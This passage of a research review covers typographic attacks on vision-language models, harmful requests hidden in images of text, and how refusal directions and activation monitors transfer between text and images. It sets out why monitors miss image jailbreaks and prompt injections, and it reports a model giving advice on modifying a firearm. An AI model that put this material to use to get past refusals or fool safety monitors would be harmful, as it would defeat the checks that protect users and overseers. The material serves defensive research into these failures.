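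$$A_{ij}\,\big(V_j - F_i\big)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to patch $j$, $V_j$ is what that patch contributes along the direction, and $F_i$ is the head's current output along that direction. A head scores high if patches containing text have a larger positive effect than the other patches. Because the formula includes $V_j$, a head that attends to text but copies little from it scores low.

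Intervening on these heads raised the average accuracy of five CLIP models on 1,000 attacked images from 55.1% to 71.7%. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) extends such tests beyond sticky notes to photographs with words edited into the scene as neon signs, street signs or engraved plates.

The same approach helped models that generate text much less than it helped CLIP. Liu and colleagues switched off heads in the image encoders of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, and accuracy on questions about images with misleading words rose by 0 to 1.7 points, a gain they call substantial. The gains may be small because many heads in these encoders carry words, or because the errors arise mainly in the language model. The method may also have missed the right heads, because these encoders have no class token and the researchers used the first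 image patch instead.

### Requests written inside images

Text in an image can contain a request or an instruction. A model that connects pictured words with typed ones may follow it. Whether the model's safety training applies depends on how similarly the model processes both kinds of text.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) compared harmful prompts as typed text with the same prompts as images of text. For GPT-4o and Claude, the image versions succeeded much less often than the typed ones. The success rates were closer for Mistral and Qwen3-VL. So putting a request into an image does not automatically get it past a model's safeguards.

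The study also degraded the images in several ways and measured the distance between each image's embedding and that of the original text. The attack worked less often as this distance grew, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.89 in the four models. At first sight, this supports the idea that closer alignment makes attacks easier.

But the embeddings came from JinaCLIP, a separate dual encoder, so the distance does not measure feature sharing inside the attacked models. Blurring makes text harder for both JinaCLIP and the attacked models to read, and that alone could produce the correlation. A test of sharing would have to change the alignment inside a model while keeping the text equally legible.

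### Refusal directions taken from text

Researchers can estimate a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests that it answers from its average on harmful requests that it refuses. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, calculated such directions from typed requests alone and tested them on images. They asked Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5 8B to caption safe and unsafe images while changing each activation $h$ to

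$$h + \alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d$$

where $d$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. This amplifies whatever amount of the direction the activation already contains. In the vast majority of layers, the models then refused unsafe images more often than safe ones. However, they also refused many safe images. In the worst case, at layer 10 of Gemma 3, they refused 96.4% of them.

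The cause was an offset between modalities. Image activations had a large component along the refusal direction whether or not the images were safe. Suppose harmless and harmful typed requests score −1 and 1 on this direction, while safe and unsafe images score 4.5 and 5.5. Amplifying the scores pushes all the images far towards refusal. If the average score for neutral images is 5, subtracting it leaves −0.5 for the safe images and 0.5 for the unsafe ones.

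D'Incà and colleagues made this correction using the average activation for randomly coloured images, which contain nothing harmful. Safe and unsafe images then separated along the text direction in all three models. Their full method amplifies only positive scores and limits the size of the change. It also increased refusals of harmful video requests, although it used no harmful images or videos to find the direction.

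The intervention shows that later layers respond to the refusal direction when the input is an image. That result alone is weak evidence of a shared feature, because a strong enough push towards refusal might work on any input. The separation between safe and unsafe images is more specific evidence, but correlational. Together, the two results suggest that the models already represent some visual harm along the text direction, with an offset that hides it.

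Models also refuse questions for reasons other than harm. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies harmless questions about pictures that do not contain enough information to answer them. It builds a direction from questions a model refused and questions it answered, then compares this with random directions and with directions built from shuffled labels. Such controls also matter when testing transfer between modalities, because a direction for declining to answer could work on images without representing danger.

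### Recognising a danger without refusing

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined requests whose text looks harmless without the accompanying image. In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text expressed the harm, compared with 53.3% when only the image revealed it.

The researchers read 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL 8B. In 37% of them, the model seemed not to notice the danger in the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous element but raised no safety concern. In one case, it identified a firearm and then gave advice about changing its parts. Most of the failures, then, were not caused by failing to recognise the object.

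The two inputs in each pair had the same unsafe image and the same intent, but only one input had explicitly harmful wording. In both Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the two inputs were close together on an axis for general meaning but well apart on an axis for refusal.

Xiao and colleagues also measured attention in the layers most involved in refusal. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention paid to text, while image patches with a harmful meaning received 2.98% of the attention paid to the image. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an image usually has many more tokens than a short question, and the dangerous object may fill only a few of them. The measurements are also correlational.

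To test causation, they subtracted the average activation for image requests the models had failed to refuse from the average for refused text requests, then added the difference to the activations for image requests. This made refusal more likely. In many layers, it also made the models more likely to refuse harmless questions about images. But at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL and layer 15 of Gemma 3, the effect was much larger for dangerous requests. These layers come just before the ones where the refusal direction has its strongest effect, so the models seem able to refuse image requests but often lack the signal that triggers refusal.

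However, the requests differ in more than modality. The purpose of an explicit request is clear from its text, while the model has to infer the purpose of a harmless question with a revealing picture by combining the two. A fairer comparison would replace the picture with a typed description, followed by the same question. If the model still refused much less often with the picture than with the description, modality would be the likely reason.

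*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites further evidence that a model can recognise harmful content without refusing. Some studies found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and others found directions that predict a behaviour but do not affect it. It also cites a finding that modalities share safety-related units unevenly. A shared feature for "firearm" is therefore not enough for refusal training to transfer to images, because the connection from that feature to refusal may depend on how the request is worded.

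### Does more sharing predict both weaknesses?

A model can connect written words to objects without connecting pictured dangers to refusal, so it can make many typographic errors and also fail to refuse dangerous image requests. Gemma 3 12B lost 47 points on the handwritten notes, and Xiao and colleagues found dangerous image requests that it failed to refuse. If the overall amount of sharing determined both weaknesses, a model that makes many typographic errors should carry refusals over to images well.

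None of these studies measures feature sharing in a set of models and compares it with both kinds of failure. There is more evidence about other causes, especially for typographic errors. The most basic is whether the model can read. In tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, several small dual encoders with limited training scored about 90% whether or not the misleading word was visible, probably because they had not learned to read the notes. Encoders that divided images into smaller patches, which preserve more detail, were generally more vulnerable.

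Training data also matters, since encoders with the same architecture scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes, depending on their dataset. One dataset gave 88.7% unfiltered, but 71.2% when filtered to keep only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as a good match. Such a filter probably favours images that show their caption as printed text, and training on those images rewards an encoder for recognising that text. The data may therefore produce the errors by training the encoder to connect words with objects, so training data and shared features can both be part of the explanation.

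Text-generating models that are better at reading text in images are not always misled by it more often. LLaVA-1.6 34B scores higher on reading tests than the smaller versions and was fooled less often by misleading labels, although all of them use the same image encoder. Its language model comes from a different family, so size may not be the only reason. A 2024 study by Kimura and colleagues tested instructions placed in images and found that models that read better were more vulnerable. An instruction may work differently from a misleading label, since a model has to read the instruction to follow it.

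Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a LLaVA model with a more robust encoder, which on its own lost 25 points to the handwritten notes instead of 65. The new model still lost 44 points, compared with 42 for the original. This result comes from one small model, whose accuracy without misleading words also fell, but it suggests that a robust encoder is not enough to make the whole model robust.

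Evidence is mixed on whether instructions in the prompt help models resist typographic attacks. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) found that telling LLaVA-1.5 to ignore written text improved its answers, but Westerhoff and colleagues found almost no change when they added a warning about typographic attacks to their prompt.

Karki and colleagues' smaller caption-free encoders would allow a sharper test of whether shared features cause typographic errors, because they recognise objects and written words but barely link the two. If shared features are the cause, a classifier trained on these encoders' activations for photographs should rarely mistake an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod. If it makes the mistake as often as CLIP does, the ability to recognise written words would alone be enough to explain the attack.

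## Can a monitor built on text catch the same content in images or audio?

A model may detect the danger in a picture and answer the request anyway, as Qwen3-VL often did in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. A monitor that reads the model's activations could still raise an alert. A monitor built from labelled text alone would be convenient if it also worked on images and speech.

### A score and a threshold

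The simplest monitor consists of a direction $w$, taken from a probe or an SAE feature, and a threshold $t$. It raises an alert for an activation $x$ if

$$w \cdot x > t$$

Suppose a monitor scores inputs along $w$, a unit vector for a dangerous concept in text, and flags scores above 0.6. A typed request that clearly expresses the concept scores 1.0. In images, the same concept may lie along a different unit vector $v$. Lee and colleagues measured a cosine distance of 0.42 between CLIP's image and text directions for baseball, which is a cosine similarity of 0.58. If the dangerous concept's two directions are as far apart as those for baseball, an image that expresses it just as strongly scores $w \cdot v = 0.58$, and the monitor doesn't flag it.

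An image with a signal only 4% stronger would trigger the alert. The figure also comes from CLIP's joint embedding space, whereas many monitors use the inner layers of a generative model, where the agreement between images and text changes with depth. So the example shows how a monitor can fail but doesn't measure how often this happens.

A constant offset between modalities causes a different problem. If every image activation contains the same extra vector $g$, the score becomes

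$$w \cdot (x + g) = w \cdot x + w \cdot g$$

Every image's score then shifts by the same amount, whether or not the image is dangerous. Recentering removes this shift by subtracting the average activation for harmless images, but it does not change the angle between $v$ and $w$.

| Monitor | Score of a harmless image | Score of a dangerous image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text direction, no offset, threshold 0.6 | 0 | 0.58 | Misses the danger |
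| Offset of +0.7 | 0.70 | 1.28 | Alerts for both |
| Offset of −0.3 | −0.30 | 0.28 | Misses the danger |
| Either offset, after recentering | 0 | 0.58 | Misses the danger |
| Recentering, with an image threshold of 0.35 | 0 | 0.58 | Catches the danger |
| Recentering, with the image direction and a threshold of 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | Catches the danger |

Lowering the image threshold catches the dangerous image but does not restore the lost accuracy. Suppose every score includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. On text, a threshold of 0.6 misses about 2% of dangerous inputs and raises false alarms for 0.1% of harmless ones. On images, a threshold of 0.35 misses about 12% and raises false alarms for 4%, because the signal is weaker relative to the same noise. A direction halfway between $w$ and $v$ would score 0.89 on both text and images, so training a probe on both modalities can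 be a reasonable compromise.

### Monitors tested on text

Monitoring activations has become more important because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives this as one reason for a change in the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The argument is not based on images.

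Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single units could serve as detectors without any training. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the units, using the passages that activate each unit most, automated descriptions of the unit, and the words its output promotes. The units generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

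These detection results also concern text. In an adapter model, one could read the same units while the model processes an image. But a unit chosen based on the text that activates it may respond to something unrelated in images, and one couldn't tell this from its text description.

Trained monitors can do well on text. *LLM Safety From Within*, by Jiao, Liu and colleagues, uses linear probes to select units from several layers and combines them into a detector. The detector outperformed leading open guard models (separate models that check for harmful content) while using 250 times fewer trainable parameters. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small classifiers on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They reached F1 scores of 0.99, 0.83 and 0.84 on three text datasets, where F1 is 1 if a monitor catches every harmful input without a false alarm. The paper leaves other modalities to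 future work.

Probes need little extra compute because they read activations that the main model has already computed. But Anthropic researchers note that probes may be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker targets.

### A refusal signal applied to images

*HiddenDetect* (2025) comes close to testing a text-based monitor on images. It measures how closely a model's activations align with a direction built from the vocabulary tokens that models use when refusing. With images, especially adversarial ones, this signal appeared in later layers than with text alone. The later it appeared, the more often attacks succeeded.

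Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, compared HiddenDetect with their own detector and with two commercial models asked to judge each input. They tested all four on jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which try to override its instructions. For HiddenDetect and their own detector, they set separate thresholds for text and images, aiming to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation examples. The table shows the percentages of attacks missed and harmless inputs flagged on the test data.

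| Monitor | Text jailbreaks missed | Text injections missed | Image jailbreaks missed | Image injections missed | False alarms, text | False alarms, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 17 | 70 | 100 | 91 | 2 | 0 |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5-vision | 39 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 11 |
| SALLIE on Gemma 3 4B | 20 | 25 | 24 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 2.2B | 30 | 76 | 100 | 59 | 0.2 | 0 |
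| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 4 | 8 | 38 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 7 | 1 | 33 | 23 | 0 | 0.2 |

HiddenDetect missed every image jailbreak but raised no false alarms on images, so a lower threshold might have caught some of the jailbreaks. We can't tell from these figures whether it still scored dangerous images higher than harmless ones.

A monitor that measures the model's tendency to refuse may fail on images, because a picture may not trigger that tendency even when the request is dangerous. The monitor would then miss the requests that the model answers. A monitor that detects the danger itself could still catch them if the model recognises the danger.

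### Training on text and images together

SALLIE compares each new input with a set of reference activations, rather than using a refusal direction or a linear probe. The set pools activations from about 65,000 harmful and harmless texts and images. At each layer, SALLIE takes the new input's activation at the last position, finds the most similar reference activations, and calculates what fraction of them came from attacks. It then averages these fractions over a range of layers.

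On Phi-3.5, the monitor caught all 646 image attacks but missed more than a third of the text attacks, so image attacks are not always harder to catch. However, the image jailbreaks and one of the two sets of image injections were text rendered as pictures. Detecting written instructions in a picture is weak evidence that a monitor would recognise a photograph of something dangerous.

Pooling the data also doesn't show that the detector uses shared features. Each score depends on only 3 to 11 neighbours. If image and text activations form separate clusters, an image's neighbours will mostly be other images, and the detector will in effect be two detectors, one for images and one for text. Removing all images from the reference set before testing on images would test whether detection transfers from text to images.

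Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, looked for shared structure more directly. At each layer, they calculated the average similarity between matching inputs, such as an image and its caption, and subtracted the average for mismatched inputs. The difference peaked at layer 22 of 28 for images in Molmo-7B and at layer 21 of 32 for speech in LLaMA-Omni. They then trained a small classifier on activations from the layer where the difference peaked.

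The classifiers detected harmful prompts with 88.3% accuracy in images and 93.1% in audio. But the researchers trained a separate classifier for each, so the results show that the layers contain useful information, but not that a classifier trained on text can use it. About 85% of the image training examples were harmful, which may encourage false alarms, so the image accuracy should be reported with a false-alarm rate.

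The audio classifier experiment came closer to testing transfer. The researchers trained the classifier on English text prompts that they had converted to speech, so each prompt existed in both forms. They could have measured transfer directly by training on the typed versions and testing on the spoken ones.

Translation tests whether a monitor recognizes the same content in a different form. In a 2026 course project, Wiryadi tested probes trained to detect high-stakes conversations on data translated into Indonesian, a language absent from their training data. The average AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a high-stakes conversation above an ordinary one) fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.897 to 0.887 at layer 32 of Gemma 3 12B. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so the number of false alarms at a fixed threshold could still have changed.

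We can't assume equally good transfer to images, which differ from typed text far more than a translation does.

A separate guard model doesn't rely on the monitored model's features. *OmniGuard* (2025), a different project from Verma and colleagues', trained guard models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on text, images, video and audio. The larger one consistently outperformed earlier guard models, but a guard model requires running a second network on every input.

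### Choosing a threshold for each modality

Azov and colleagues also tested how much of a monitor has to be adjusted for each model. In one version, the detector for a given modality used the same settings on every model. In another, they adjusted only the threshold. In a third, they also chose the layers, the number of neighbours and the amount of data compression for each model. The table gives the F1 scores.

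| Model and input | Common settings | New threshold only | All settings adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3, text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3, images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, text | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |
| Gemma 4 E2B, images | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |

The jump from 0.50 to 0.99 shows that the detector already separated harmful from harmless images in Phi-3.5, and only the threshold was wrong. The common threshold had to keep false alarms low on both Phi-3.5 and Gemma 3, so the model whose harmless images scored higher would have determined it. That model was probably Gemma 3, which would explain why adjusting its threshold separately left its image score unchanged.

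Gemma 3 improved on images only when the other settings changed too. Its best layers were 0 to 16 for text but 17 to 33 for images, so a monitor that reads only the best text layers could miss the best image signal. SmolVLM2 still scored only 0.57 on text and 0.44 on images after full adjustment.

A threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another. The researchers set the detector's threshold to allow false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless validation data, but on the test data it flagged 6% of harmless texts for Gemma 3 and 11% of harmless images for Phi-3.5. Averages can also hide complete failures. On Gemma 3, the detector missed only 1% of one set of image injections but all 140 in the other. Averaging the activations over all positions, instead of using only the last position, caught 76% of those 140.

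### Warning signs and real dangers

A feature shared across modalities can also cause false alarms. If a feature for explosives responds to both photographs and words, it may respond to a sign warning about explosives, even though the sign is not a request for help in causing an explosion. News photographs, film posters and safety labels raise the same problem.

Text monitors already struggle to distinguish unsafe prompts from those that merely sound unsafe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on both kinds of prompt in four language models. The probes' AUC on that dataset was 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the words. On prompts by other authors, their AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

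These mistakes matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful and another 200 only mention something dangerous. If a monitor catches all 10 harmful requests and flags 30% of those 200, it raises at least 60 false alerts along with the 10 correct ones.

A monitor can reduce such errors by combining the topic with the purpose of the request. Suppose one feature represents explosives and another represents a request for instructions, and each has the value 1 when present. A probe that gives both a weight of 0.4 and flags scores above 0.6 would flag a request for bomb-making instructions, which scores 0.8, but not a warning sign, which scores 0.4. But a large warning sign that raises the explosives feature to 2 would also score 0.8. Limiting each feature's contribution would prevent this.

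The purpose of a request may depend on both the image and the question, as in the requests that Xiao and colleagues studied. A monitor that reads only the image patches before the question has no access to the question. By the last position, the model has had a chance to combine the image and the question.

### How to test a monitor across modalities

The test should present the same requests in each form, because a change of dataset can by itself make a classifier much less accurate. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reports that ProCap, a classifier for harmful combinations of images and text, had a macro-F1 of 80.8% on its own dataset but 47.3% and 49.8% on two others. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless inputs, and random guessing on a balanced dataset gives about 50%. If a text monitor did this badly on a new set of images, the cause might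 be the change of dataset rather than the switch from text to images.

Researchers could test whether the monitor handles a change of form by giving it the same requests as typed text, audio recordings and images of the words. Photographs need a separate test, in which a photograph replaces a typed description and the question stays the same. Researchers should set the monitor's threshold on text before testing the other forms, then report misses, false alarms and AUC for each.

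If a probe trained on text has a high AUC on images but makes many errors at the text threshold, its image scores are probably shifted or scaled differently, and a new threshold may fix the problem. If the AUC is low, the next step is to train a new probe on images at the same layer. If that works, it suggests that the layer contains the information but represents it along a different direction. If it fails, other layers or better training data are worth trying.

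F1 alone is a poor basis for accepting a monitor. Azov and colleagues' test set had about 1,550 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.76. In the same comparison, a detector that received only the text accompanying each image scored 0.81 on the image attacks while flagging 53% of harmless inputs. Testing a monitor with the images removed would show whether it uses them at all.

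The harmless examples should include warning signs and other mentions of danger. To test whether the monitor detects purpose, researchers could show it the same photograph of a warning sign twice, once with a question about what the sign means and once with a request to make what it warns about. They should also hold out whole datasets and rendering styles for testing, and report the results for each separately, so that an average doesn't hide a complete failure on one kind of attack.

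A test needs many harmless examples to show that a monitor has a low false-alarm rate. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 1,000 independent harmless images, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such images with no false alarms. Every other modality needs a separate set of similar size.
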